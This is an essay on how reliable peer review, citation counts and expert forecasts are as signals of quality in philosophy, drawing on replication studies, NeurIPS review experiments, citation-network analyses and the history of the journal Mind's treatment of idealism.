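No correlation can exceed 1, so a score's validity, meaning its correlation with soundness, cannot exceed √r, where r is the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.34, the limit is √0.34, or about 0.58. One referee's score would therefore account for at most 34% of the variation in soundness, even if whatever referees' scores have in common reflected soundness perfectly.

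Averaging several referees' scores raises the limit on validity, because their individual quirks partly cancel. The limit is about 0.71 with two referees and 0.78 with three. The actual validity could be much lower. If the component common to all referees' scores correlates at only 0.5 with soundness, then one referee's score correlates with soundness at about 0.29, the average of two at about 0.36, and the average of any number at no more than 0.5.

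In their statistical model of the 2014 scores, Cortes and Lawrence call the part of a score that reviewers share "objective". This part made up about half the variation after they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers. But it includes any prejudice that reviewers share, which is one reason Cortes and Lawrence warn against putting too much emphasis on consistency.

### Whether referees ought to agree

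These figures are very low by the standards of psychological testing. Lee notes that intelligence tests score above 0.9 on reliability, essay marking about 0.6 and the Rorschach inkblot test about 0.2, and that testing specialists treat a test with too little reliability as invalid. She argues that it is too hasty to dismiss peer review on these grounds, because some disagreement between referees is reasonable.

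One of her examples is an editor who deliberately picks referees with different expertise. Suppose the soundness of a paper on Kant's view of probability depends only on the quality of its history and its mathematics, which matter equally and vary independently. A historian judges the history perfectly, and a mathematician judges the mathematics perfectly. Their scores will have no correlation, so the reliability is zero. But each score has a correlation of about 0.71 with the paper's overall soundness, and the two scores together determine it exactly. The square-root limit fails here because the part of each score that the other referee doesn't share reflects knowledge about the paper.

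Low agreement is less worrying if editors divide the work among referees and read the reports for their content. In Lee and Schunn's survey, 38% of editors said they gave some thought to choosing referees with differing viewpoints. This is not quite the same as dividing the work, because referees from rival camps may know the same facts about the paper and simply weigh them differently.

Lee's other argument is about referees who apply the same criterion. Thomas Kuhn observed that two scientists who both value accuracy can disagree about which theory is more accurate because they care about different phenomena. Likewise, two referees who both want originality may look for it in different places. Agreement on individual criteria is indeed low, for example 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology at the Australian Research Council. Researchers who compared more than 400 reviews of 153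 psychology manuscripts found that two referees of the same paper rarely shared even one criticism. A commenter at Daily Nous says much the same of philosophy, and advises authors to ignore a rejecting referee and try the next journal. Another, who has refereed more than 180 papers, replies that most of the criticisms he receives are relevant and need an answer.

Both commenters could be right. If a paper has six real weaknesses and each referee mentions two, the reports will often have nothing in common even though every criticism is fair. Wray (2025) defends peer review on somewhat similar grounds in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*. He thinks critics overemphasise agreement, and that refereeing is effective at finding mistakes. This defence makes most sense when everyone can see a mistake once someone points it out. A referee who spots an invalid inference has usually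 helped the author, whatever the other referee says. But philosophy referees also object to premises, and the author may reasonably reply that the referee is mistaken.

Lee leaves open whether most disagreement is reasonable, and says researchers would have to read the reports to find out. Her argument is more reassuring for a discipline than for an author, whose paper's fate can depend on which reasonable referee the editor happened to choose.

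### The author's name

The most famous experiment on prestige is also one of the hardest to interpret. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve papers by psychologists at leading departments and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the original names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Three journals noticed that the papers were resubmissions. The other nine sent them to referees, and eight rejected the papers they had already published, often for what the referees called serious methodological flaws.

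Boudreau (2026) describes the problems with Peters and Ceci's experiment in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, an overview of 52 experiments on peer review. The field had moved on, so the resubmitted papers may have looked dated, and different referees read them. An invented institute with an odd name probably put referees off more than an ordinary university would have. Peters and Ceci had also planned to resubmit some rejected papers under famous names but had to stop before they could, so the experiment tested only half of the idea.

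There is also the matter of chance. These journals rejected about 80% of what they received. If each of the nine papers had simply faced the usual odds, the probability of at least eight rejections would be

9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.44.

Prejudice against unknown authors therefore isn't needed to explain the result. It would still be embarrassing for the journals, because papers that had already passed review ought to do better than the average submission.

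Jürgen Huber and colleagues ran a much cleaner test, published in 2022 as *Nobel and Novice*. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate, and randomly varied which author's name, if any, the reviewers saw. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's.

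To the extent that a referee's verdict depends on the author's name, it adds nothing to what an editor can learn from the author's reputation. The name is still evidence of quality if laureates write better papers on average, and Boudreau points out that using it can be rational when quality is hard to see. But the editor doesn't need a referee to obtain that evidence.

This experiment suggests that hiding names should help, but trials of anonymous review have found smaller effects. Boudreau counts it among the reforms that changed verdicts only slightly. In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, referees noticed on average about two of eight planted errors, with no clear difference between those who knew who the authors were and those who didn't. These results are compatible with the experiment, because few submissions come from Nobel laureates, so there is usually less prestige to hide, and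 the BMJ trial measured how many errors referees noticed rather than how generous they were.

Nine in ten of the philosophy journals Lee and Schunn surveyed hid authors' names from referees, but at about 81% the editors, who issue desk rejections, could see them. On average, editors desk-rejected 20% of submissions when they knew the names and 30% when they didn't. This doesn't show whether prestige mattered, because nobody reported who wrote the papers. One participant in the Daily Nous discussion of acceptance rates says that referees, too, often find out who the author is by searching for the paper, and that this is the usual reason for not putting drafts online.

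### Filtering and ranking

Most attempts to improve referees' judgments have changed something else, such as how quickly they report. At the Journal of Public Economics, a shorter deadline cut the median time for a report from about 48 days to 35, and a payment of $100 cut it to 27, without measurably altering what referees recommended. Training and written feedback made little difference to the quality of reports at a medical journal. The choice of referee did change evaluations. In one experiment by Boudreau and others, small random differences in how close a reviewer's field was to a proposal shifted scores by nearly a point.

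Boudreau nevertheless thinks that peer review is useful, and argues that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. When the US National Academy of Sciences had new reviewers assess 150 grant proposals around the late 1970s, the new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.66. The new scores would have reversed the funding decision for 25% to 30% of the proposals, but most of the disagreement was about proposals close to the funding line.

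Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it seems. Referees at an emergency medicine journal received a paper with planted errors. They missed most of the errors, but only 15 of 203 recommended acceptance, which Boudreau takes as a success for screening. No other group of referees read the paper without the errors, and they might have rejected that version too.

At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 51% chance of rejection by the other, whereas a paper that one had rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. This asymmetry arises because the conference rejects most papers. Random committees with the same acceptance rate would give 77% and 23%, and the real committees reduced both figures by about a third. The figures therefore don't show that committees are better at spotting bad papers than good ones.

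A better test is to raise the bar and see what happens to agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues did this with the committees' own recommendations:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |

Judges agree barely more than chance would predict on which papers are the best. The last row covers papers chosen for talks and other special attention, and the committees considered breadth of interest as well as quality, so part of the drop in agreement may come from the change in criteria. Philosophy editors consider breadth of interest too. If philosophy journals follow a similar pattern, those that accept between 2% and 8% of submissions are asking referees to make the distinctions on which they agree least. Many rejected papers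 would then be about as good as the published ones, although refereeing might still keep out a lot of bad work.

### Referees who want to be persuaded

Philosophers complain, more specifically, that referees reject papers that fail to persuade them. In the Daily Nous discussion of the Journal of Philosophy's figures, one commenter says that a trained philosopher can always find something objectionable, and bets that some of the best essays by W. V. Quine or Saul Kripke would be rejected today. Another says he often writes in his referee reports that a paper needn't convince the reviewer to deserve publication. A third says the reports he receives have been much nastier since he began defending right-wing conclusions instead of left-wing ones. He is comparing different papers, so the later ones may just have been worse.

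If the complaint is accurate, refereeing will tend to reproduce the profession's existing opinion. Suppose 70% of specialists accept a view and 30% reject it. Suppose also that each approves only papers whose conclusion they share. A journal that requires two favourable reports will then publish 49% of the competent papers in favour of the view and 9% of the equally competent papers against it. If authors write the same number of each, readers will find more than five times as many defences as attacks. This imbalance only reflects and exaggerates the split among specialists, but readers may well take it as a sign that the arguments for the view are stronger.

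Real referees are surely better than this, and the Australasian Journal of Philosophy asks them to be. But some of the effect would remain even if they tried hard to be fair, because objections to a view they already think is false come to mind easily and seem decisive.

Chappell proposes asking referees whether a paper is likely to be widely cited or still worth reading in a century, which would at least give them something to judge other than whether they agree with it. NeurIPS tried a similar question in 2014, when reviewers had to score a paper's quality and also say whether it might have a major impact. Their answers about impact predicted the citations of accepted papers slightly better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. But Cortes and Lawrence found that the two committees' answers about impact had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for quality.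 The question allowed only two answers, which probably lowered the figure. Still, a philosophy journal that adopted Chappell's questions should probably not expect its referees to agree with each other more often than they do now, and they would give less attention to whether the argument works.

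## How the same signals perform where the truth later comes out

Psychologists and economists also rely on referees, citations and expert opinion, but they sometimes find out later whether a published finding was right, when someone repeats the experiment. They can therefore test how reliable these signals are, which philosophers can't do within their own field.

Researchers *replicate* a study by testing the same question on new data. They usually count the attempt a success if the effect appears again in the same direction and is too large to attribute easily to chance. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried this with 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about 49% replicated. Across thirteen definitions of success, the figure ranged from 29% to 75%. A replication can also fail because the replicators made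 a mistake. Replication is therefore a noisier check on a finding than a hurricane's path is on a forecast, but it doesn't depend on how much colleagues admired the original paper.

### Citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the papers had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, those papers had on average 153 more citations than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replications came out, and only 12% of the later citations they examined mentioned the failure.

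Gelman (2024), in a blog post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, noted that the press release had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". He also quoted and agreed with Carol Ting's criticism that one replication and a statistical cutoff can't sort papers into replicable and non-replicable. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure without a cutoff, the size of the replication's effect relative to the original. Papers that did better on this measure again had fewer citations, but the result was only marginally significant.

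The gap is also less general than the title suggests. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that it is small and not significant in psychology alone. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, used 190 replication attempts, mostly in psychology, and their data favoured the hypothesis that citations are unrelated to replication. The safer conclusion is that citations are of very little use for predicting whether a finding will replicate, not that highly cited findings are less likely to replicate.

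Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that unreliable papers may sometimes attract more citations because referees and editors lower their standards for interesting results, though they could not test this explanation. A commenter on Gelman's post thinks this could happen without lower standards, since a surprising result is more likely both to be a fluke and to attract attention.

The way journals select papers could also produce this pattern. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, half of them sound and half of them exciting, with no connection between the two, and publishes every paper that is sound, exciting or both. It will publish 25 dull papers, all of them sound, and 50 exciting papers, half of them sound. If readers mostly cite exciting papers, the published unsound papers will have more citations on average than the sound ones. Philosophy journals also select for both interest and soundness,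 so the same thing could happen there without anyone being able to detect it.

Citations also don't reliably fall after contrary evidence appears. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers and estimated that a failed replication came with a 14% drop in citations. It compared each paper with its own earlier trend, so other changes in the field may explain some of the drop. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little sign that citations adjusted after 95 psychology replications. In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) matched replicated studies with others that had nearly the same citation history before the replication. It found no citation penalty for studies whose results the replicators rejected.

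The closest thing in this literature to a philosophical reply is probably the critical comment in the American Economic Review. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala examined replications published there as comments between 2010 and 2020. Few authors cited the comments, and citations of the original papers did not change even when a comment had diagnosed a substantive problem. They also surveyed the replicators and original authors, who often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. Economists have data to argue over, so replies in philosophy are unlikely to settle disputes any better.

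Systems biology, where researchers publish computer models of living systems, is a more encouraging case. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with reproducible models had on average 3.4 more citations than the rest. This may be because researchers who try to reuse a model soon discover if it doesn't run. Citations might follow quality better in fields where researchers normally try out what is in a paper before citing it.

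### Expert forecasts

Experts do better when asked directly whether a finding will replicate. One way to ask is through a prediction market, where researchers trade contracts that pay out if the replication succeeds, so the price gives a rough probability of success. The first large market of this kind covered 41 of the psychology studies, and its final prices were on the right side of 50% for 71% of them. This was a modest improvement over predicting failure every time, which would have been right for 61%, because 25 of the 41 studies failed to replicate.

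The newest results come from SCORE, the research programme that also produced Tyner and colleagues' replications. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for 3,000 papers in two ways and checked them against 37 replications. Surveys and prediction markets together classified 73% correctly, and small groups holding structured discussions of each claim classified 68%, a difference of about two papers. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either method had about a 76% chance of rating the first more likely to replicate. This is clearly better than guessing, but with only 37 cases the accuracy figures could easily be seven points too high or too low.

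Other recent results are weaker. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. The correlation for a simple survey was 0.26, which is compatible with no relationship. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compares replication results across SCORE with human and machine predictions. The median correlation was 0.23, so a typical set of predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

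The machine systems in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) were built to predict how human experts would assess each claim. They matched the general spread of the human judgments modestly well, but failed to tell the claims that replicated from those that didn't. This failure may not be due to the use of machines as such. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a contest to forecast replications by computer. No team in the first round beat a constant forecast of 50%, but in the second round, with different claims, every team's best model did.

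Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the papers traders expected to fail had more citations than the ones they trusted. So citation counts did not reflect some of the doubts that researchers in these fields had about findings. If philosophers are similar, asking them anonymously whether an argument works might be more informative than counting its citations. But the traders were not acting as referees, and knowing that an outcome would settle their bets may have made them more careful and candid. Their success doesn't show that the original referees' recommendations depended much on whether the findings were true.

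### Prestigious journals

A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent papers receive in a year, and universities often use it to measure standing. Dougherty and Horne found that papers in journals with higher impact factors were, if anything, less likely to replicate, although a model with no relationship fitted the data almost as well. Among 100 of the psychology studies, the prestige of the first author's institution didn't predict replication either. These studies weren't a random sample of psychology and had all passed peer review, so the comparison can't show whether prestigious journals reject more bad work.

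Prestigious journals did better on a more basic measure, the consistency of their reported statistics. Dougherty and Horne used data from a program that recalculates statistical results from other numbers printed beside them. In journals with the lowest impact factors, about 4% of results had an error that changed whether the effect counted as significant, compared with just under 2% in journals with the highest. Nearly all of the improvement was at the low end, among journals with impact factors below 2. This fits the suggestion that refereeing is better at keeping out bad work than at ranking good work, but more careful authors or copy-editors could also explain it.

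Any referee with a calculator could have found these errors, but evidently referees don't always check, because about one in eight of the 45,144 articles contained at least one. The errors also tended to favour the authors, with 8,515 results wrongly reported as significant and 1,589 wrongly reported as not significant. The true numbers are probably less lopsided, because the program sometimes misread one common test in a way that would wrongly add results to the first group.

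### Refereed proofs

Mathematical proofs are a closer comparison for philosophy, since everything a reader needs is supposed to be in the text or in the works it cites. We have individual cases but no good estimate of the error rate for refereed proofs, because mathematicians have mostly chosen important or difficult proofs for formal checking rather than a random sample.

Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky describes two of his own mistakes in his essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). The first was in a paper he wrote in the early 1990s. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. He found the error himself around 1999 and proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications. The second mistake was worse, because the main theorem of a paper he had published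 with Mikhail Kapranov was false. Carlos Simpson circulated an argument against the theorem in 1998 but couldn't say which step of the proof was wrong, and Voevodsky kept believing the proof until 2013. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they already know to be correct.

Formal checking has mostly found repairable errors, as in the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, reported that colleagues had found a faulty proof of a lemma in a decades-old paper on which a lot of later work relied. Specialists soon pointed to another proof. Mathematicians seem to be better at judging whether a theorem is true than at checking every line of its proof, perhaps because they also try special cases and notice when results conflict.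 But people choose theorems to formalise partly because they already trust them, so these projects would tend to miss false ones.

### Whether the results carry over

One reason to expect worse from philosophers is that experts in other fields have had outcomes to learn from. A psychologist has seen experiments fail, if only in her own laboratory, and can learn what the failures had in common, such as small samples. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that market prices still predicted replication after controlling for the original study's statistical power, which depends heavily on sample size, so the traders had noticed something else as well. Philosophers have no such outcomes to learn from. They couldn't even run a proper prediction market, because nothing would settle the bets except, perhaps, a later survey of philosophers, and then traders would be forecasting their colleagues' opinions.

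The replication results may understate how well these signals work for some parts of philosophy. A careful reader can often tell from a paper alone whether its conclusion follows from its premises, whereas no referee can tell from a paper alone how a new group of participants will behave. Philosophy papers are also usually easier to follow step by step than research mathematics, and they have plenty of hostile readers. Philosophers are therefore probably better at spotting invalid arguments than social scientists are at spotting unreliable findings.

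The trouble is how little this settles. The case of the stopped clock gives us this argument:

1. If knowledge is justified true belief, the woman knows what time it is.
2. She doesn't know what time it is.
3. So knowledge is not justified true belief.

The step to the conclusion is as good as any step in a proof, and nobody disputes it. The first premise is nearly as easy to check, though someone could argue that looking at a stopped clock doesn't give her a good enough reason. The second premise is a judgment about the case, and nothing else in the argument supports it. A mathematician starts from axioms or theorems that colleagues already accept, or from assumptions stated as part of the theorem. A philosopher normally wants to show that the conclusion is true, not just that it follows from the premises, so the premises must be true too.

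Philosophers can also easily make an invalid argument valid by adding a premise. "Brains are physical, so minds are physical" is invalid, but it becomes valid if the author adds "if brains are physical, then minds are physical". A sceptic will reject the new premise for the same reasons she rejected the old inference. Refereeing might therefore remove nearly every invalid argument from the journals without making the published conclusions much more likely to be true.

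Several other parts of a philosophy paper resemble a proof. Readers can check whether a theory implies the verdict its critic attributes to it, whether two claims contradict each other, and whether a definition covers the cases its author says it covers. They can also check whether a word such as "free" keeps the same meaning from one premise to the next, but this is harder, and someone would have to settle the meaning before a proof assistant could be used. Judgments about cases don't resemble proofs, nor do claims that one theory explains the evidence better than another or that one consideration outweighs another.

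The evidence from psychology applies directly to empirical premises in philosophy. A philosopher who cites a famous experiment to argue that character hardly affects behaviour is relying on a result that may not replicate. A referee trained only in philosophy is unlikely to be better than the prediction markets at guessing whether it will.

Anti-realists have a reason to be slightly more optimistic about judgments on cases. If the right answer to a moral question is whatever we would endorse after reflecting well, then a philosopher gets some feedback whenever she thinks longer about a case and changes her view. This feedback is much weaker than a failed experiment, since she may have changed her view because her colleagues changed theirs.

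## Publication and citation records: fashion and prestige

Citation counts were nearly useless for predicting which psychology findings would replicate. They could be more useful in philosophy, where authors cite sparingly. Healy (2013), in *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy*, examined two decades of articles in four leading journals and found only about 15 references per article. He takes this as a sign that philosophers seldom cite out of ritual, so their references show fairly well what the field is discussing. The references don't show whether philosophers accept the ideas they discuss.

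### What a citation can mean

A citation database counts each citation as one, whatever the reason for it. A philosopher may cite a paper because she accepts its conclusion and wants to build on it, or because she wants to refute it. She may also cite it to show readers where a debate stands, or as a courtesy, perhaps to a colleague who might referee her paper.

Petrovich, in *Accumulation of knowledge in para-scientific areas*, sorted citations by their function in 60 papers published in leading analytic philosophy journals between 1950 and 2009. In his *Reply to Brad Wray*, he explains that some of his categories cover citations of a shared literature, others cover work the author builds on, and others cover claims the author attacks. He would expect few critical citations if philosophy worked like a settled science. He found that analytic philosophy had begun to accumulate knowledge after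 the Second World War, but without a corresponding rise in consensus, perhaps because the field was breaking up into subfields. His sample is small, though, at about one paper per year.

A refuted paper could be among the most cited. If forty authors attack its claim and five defend it, the paper has 45 citations. A paper that makes a correct point everyone accepts at once may have hardly any, because nobody has anything to add.

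David Lewis's book *On the Plurality of Worlds* argues that other possible worlds are as real as our own. Few philosophers believe this, but Healy (2013), in *Lewis and the Women*, found 131 citations of the book in the four journals he studied, second only to the 180 for Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. He explains that when everyone wants to talk about a work, an author has to cite it even to say why she won't discuss it. Similarly, Vann McGee argued in 1985 that there are counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Philosophers still use the rule constantly, yet Weatherson (2024), in *A Break in the Citation Patterns*, lists McGee's article among the fifteen from 1984 to 1988 that philosophers cited most between 2018 and 2022.

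Lewis and McGee may well deserve the attention, since people can learn a lot from an argument for a false conclusion. But their citation counts would look the same if their conclusions were true. Petrovich and Buonomo therefore argue that a work's raw citation score should be sharply distinguished from its philosophical quality. Counting only supporting citations would give a better proxy for what philosophers accept, but someone would have to read each citation in context.

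### How unequally philosophers spread their attention

Healy (2015), in *Gender and Citation in Four General Interest Philosophy Journals, 1993–2013*, examined citations from any source to about 2,100 articles in the same four journals. Almost a fifth of the articles had no citations, and just over half had five or fewer. An article needed only 25 citations to be in the top tenth and 75 to be in the top hundredth. The most cited article had just under 300.

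These figures understate how often philosophy articles are cited, because some of the articles were new when Healy counted and his database omits citations in books. For *How Often Are Philosophy Articles Actually Cited?*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) chose 90 articles at random from the 2012 volumes of six general journals and looked them up on Google Scholar ten years later. Only three had no citations, and the median was 20. About half the citations to the articles he checked dated from 2018 or later, with no sign of a decline, so the totals will probably keep growing.

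| Journals | Mean citations | Median citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two elite journals | 50 | 36 |
| Two mid-ranked journals | 25 | 8 |
| Two unranked but reputable journals | 17 | 12 |

Each row has only 30 articles, too few to make much of the mid-ranked journals' low median. But the gap between the elite and unranked journals is surprisingly modest, as Schwitzgebel notes, given that the *Philosophical Review*, one of the two elite journals, accepts about twelve of 600 submissions a year.

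Attention is far more concentrated at the very top. Healy built a co-citation network from the roughly 34,000 references in his journals' articles, linking two works whenever the same article cited both. He kept only the 526 works with at least ten citations, and a program grouped them by how often articles cited them together. The largest clusters were around Kripke and Lewis in metaphysics. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, had its own cluster, and philosophy of mind had two, one about consciousness and one about how thoughts can be about things. Lewis wrote 33 of the 526 works, or 6.3%, while all the women on the list together wrote 19.

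Healy argues that the few most-cited works matter because they set the topics everyone else must write about, so getting into a leading journal only lets most authors discuss somebody else's topic. On average, women's articles in his journals received about as many citations as men's, but none of the articles with more than about 75 citations was by a woman. Chance could explain this. Women wrote 12.5% of the articles, so if gender made no difference, the probability that none of the top 21 would be by a woman is 0.875²¹, or about 6%. Chance is a less plausible explanation for how few of the 526 works are by women, but Healy had no count of the works that authors could have cited instead.

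*Citation Networks in Philosophy* (Healy 2013) describes the Matthew effect in citation, where works with many citations attract still more. This effect alone can produce large differences in citations between equally good papers. Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and every later author cites one of them with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. By the time they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one paper will have at least three times as many citations as the other. Real authors also respond to what is in a paper, but the example shows that a threefold gap need not indicate any difference in quality.

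### How topics rise and fall

Weatherson's *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1* applies a computer model to about 32,000 articles published in twelve leading journals between 1876 and 2013. The model uses only the number of times each word appears in each article. It finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how likely each article is to belong to each topic. Weatherson chose 90 topics after some experimentation.

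Some of these topics rose and fell steeply. Psychology made up 10.3% of articles in 1901 but averages 1.9% over the whole period, according to the book's section *Philosophy of Mind*. "Wide content", the idea that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, peaked at 2.4% in 1992, about twenty years after the papers that made it famous. Such delays were normal. Work resembling today's epistemology hardly appeared until well after Gettier's article of 1963. Broader subjects were usually steadier, because when one topic faded, another from the same part of philosophy tended to take its place. Philosophy of language, for example, made up about a tenth of articles from the middle of the century onwards, though its topics changed completely.

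Because the model relies on vocabulary, it can classify a new style as a new subject. The section *Strengths and Weaknesses* gives the hypothetical example of philosophers all switching from "objections" and "theories" to "worries" and "accounts". Something like this happened in British philosophy in the 1950s, when many authors began discussing old problems in everyday language.

Articles also rise and fall in citation rankings. For each publication period, Weatherson compared the fifteen articles that philosophers cited most often soon after publication with the fifteen they cited most often in 2018–2022. Seven articles from 2000–2004 are on both lists, but only three from 1984–1988 are. Tyler Burge's "Individualism and Psychology", which is about wide content, was first on the early list for 1984–1988 but is missing from the later one. Sally Haslanger's 2000 article on what gender and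 race are didn't make the early list for its period but is second on the later one, with 182 citations. Readers may have been slow to see how good it was, or philosophers may have become more interested in gender and race.

Early citation counts are a poor guide even to later ones. Weatherson's explanation for the 1980s, which he calls speculative, is that many of the popular articles made small improvements to debates of the time, especially about how the mind relates to the physical world, and there was little reason to cite these fifteen years later.

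The number of articles on a topic will fall whether philosophers resolve it or lose interest in it. To tell which happened, we could read the last articles in the debate. If philosophers resolved the question, supporting citations should replace critical ones, some former opponents should say they changed their minds, and authors in neighbouring debates should start using the answer as a premise. If they lost interest, the last objections should remain unanswered, and specialists surveyed today should be about as divided as before. A revival of the same dispute twenty years later would also suggest that nobody had settled it.

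The verification principle may be a case of resolution. Roughly, it holds that a claim about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. In Weatherson's model, articles that repair the principle after a counterexample, only to invite another, are so numerous that they nearly form a topic of their own. The repairs probably stopped because most people had concluded that none would work, though some may just have been tired of the subject. Either way, philosophers gave up on a proposed answer without agreeing on what makes a claim meaningful.

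A third possibility is that the topic moved to other journals. In a 2024 book, Petrovich compared every reference in five leading journals between 1980 and 2020. He treated each year as a list of counts, one for each cited work, and measured how similar two years a and b were by

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

which is 1 if the two years divided their citations in the same proportions and 0 if they had no cited work in common. The similarity dropped between the years before and after roughly 2000, and Petrovich suggests that the growth of epistemology was largely responsible. Weatherson points out that Ernest Sosa had become editor of two of the five journals around that time, and that they then published more epistemology. Some of this work would previously have appeared in specialist journals. When Weatherson repeated the comparison with 100 journals and a selected list of 6,000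 articles, he found no sharp break.

Charles Pence, who reviewed the book favourably, warns that such results depend on many small choices about what to include, and that studies of philosophy will soon have to include books. He also notes Petrovich's caution that citation networks don't directly show what anyone in a field believes. Citation networks therefore can't establish that a topic declined because one side had won the argument.

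### Whether editors removed the idealists

Katzav and Vaesen argue in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (2017) that editors of the British journal *Mind* drove out schools of philosophy that nobody had defeated in argument. The main one was British idealism, which held that reality is ultimately mental, either a single mind-like whole (absolute idealism) or a community of minds (pluralistic idealism).

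G. E. Moore became editor of *Mind* in 1921 and said he would continue his predecessor's policy of impartiality between schools. The journal's contents were consistent with this for about four years, then changed abruptly. Katzav and Vaesen find no full-length article in favour of pluralistic idealism from 1926 until at least 1940, and only three in favour of absolute idealism. *Mind* published at least twelve full-length articles in philosophical psychology, which tried to solve philosophical problems by psychological analysis, in 1920–1923, and eight in the fourteen years from 1926 to 1939.

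They blame Moore because the change was so sudden and because he decided almost alone what to print. Idealists were still productive, and other British journals, such as *Philosophy* and the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, kept publishing them. The *Philosophical Quarterly* started in 1950 with an idealist as its editor.

Geoffrey Warnock had given a different account in 1976, in which rival schools competed in *Mind* during the 1930s and an orthodoxy emerged only during the Second World War. Katzav and Vaesen reply that the exchanges he mentions weren't that sort of contest. One was a fairly narrow dispute about using modern logic to analyse language. In another, Gilbert Ryle criticised R. G. Collingwood in 1935, and Collingwood answered in private letters, saying that no editor would consider publishing his reply. The only defence of Collingwood that *Mind* printed was a short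 note by someone else. A reader who judged idealism by how well it survived criticism in *Mind* would have seen many objections and few answers, whether or not good answers existed.

Ryle succeeded Moore and remained editor until the early 1970s. Like Moore, he decided on submissions more or less alone. He published much less history of philosophy and almost nothing longer than about twenty pages, whereas Moore had printed long articles in instalments. He also ran many short notes that attacked earlier articles. Katzav and Vaesen think this encouraged a piecemeal and combative style that journals still favour. They report in a companion study that analytic philosophers took over the *Philosophical Review* in the late 1940s and largely excluded speculative philosophy, which makes claims about reality as a whole.

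The counts are good evidence that *Mind* stopped publishing defences of idealism while people were still writing them, but weaker evidence about why, because we don't know what Moore rejected. The counts would look much the same if idealists had sent him fewer papers after 1925, or worse ones. F. H. Bradley and James Ward, two leading idealists, had died in 1924 and 1925, which could have sped up a decline already under way. A record of submissions, or Moore's letters to rejected authors, would help to show why the defences stopped appearing.

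Weatherson's topic model gives a rather different impression of Moore. It shows a huge amount of idealism in the journals between the wars, and Weatherson comments that Moore doesn't seem to have steered *Mind* particularly towards his own kind of work. These findings are partly compatible with Katzav and Vaesen's. The model identifies idealism by its vocabulary, so it would probably count an attack on an idealist as an article about idealism, and Katzav and Vaesen agree that such attacks continued. Moore could also have turned idealists away without favouring his own followers.

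A more serious problem is that the change of editor and the arguments against idealism could both explain why it disappeared from *Mind*. Moore had published "The Refutation of Idealism" there in 1903, long before he controlled the journal. If arguments like his had already persuaded many younger philosophers, a partisan editor may only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway. Katzav and Vaesen themselves say that Moore and Ryle were not the only or even the main people responsible for how philosophy developed. One could check whether idealism lasted longer in journals that idealists edited. If it disappeared from them at about the same time, *Mind*'s editors can't have mattered so much.

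Katzav and Vaesen want to make such exclusion harder today. They argue that philosophers disagree so widely that nobody has established any school's methods as reliable, so journals should treat different standards of acceptance as epistemically equal. They propose more varied editorial boards, published referee reports and a rejection rate of around 60%, compared with an average of 88% at the journals that answered a survey covering 2013. Journals could go further by posting any paper that passes a basic check and letting anyone review it in public, as several geoscience journals do. Katzav and Vaesen would even consider letting authors decide when their papers are final.

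Katzav and Vaesen answer the worry about workload by calculating that if everyone who submits also referees, and each philosopher submits five papers a year that need two referees each, then each has to write ten reports. The arithmetic is right, but specialists currently decline most invitations to referee. Another worry is that journals would publish weak arguments. They accept this up to a point, since some traditions give weak arguments a legitimate place, though they would still select for novelty and significance. But a lack of proof that any method is reliable doesn't show that all methods are equally reliable, and only supports trying several of them. Journals could publish idealists and mystics and still ask referees to catch invalid inferences and misquotations.

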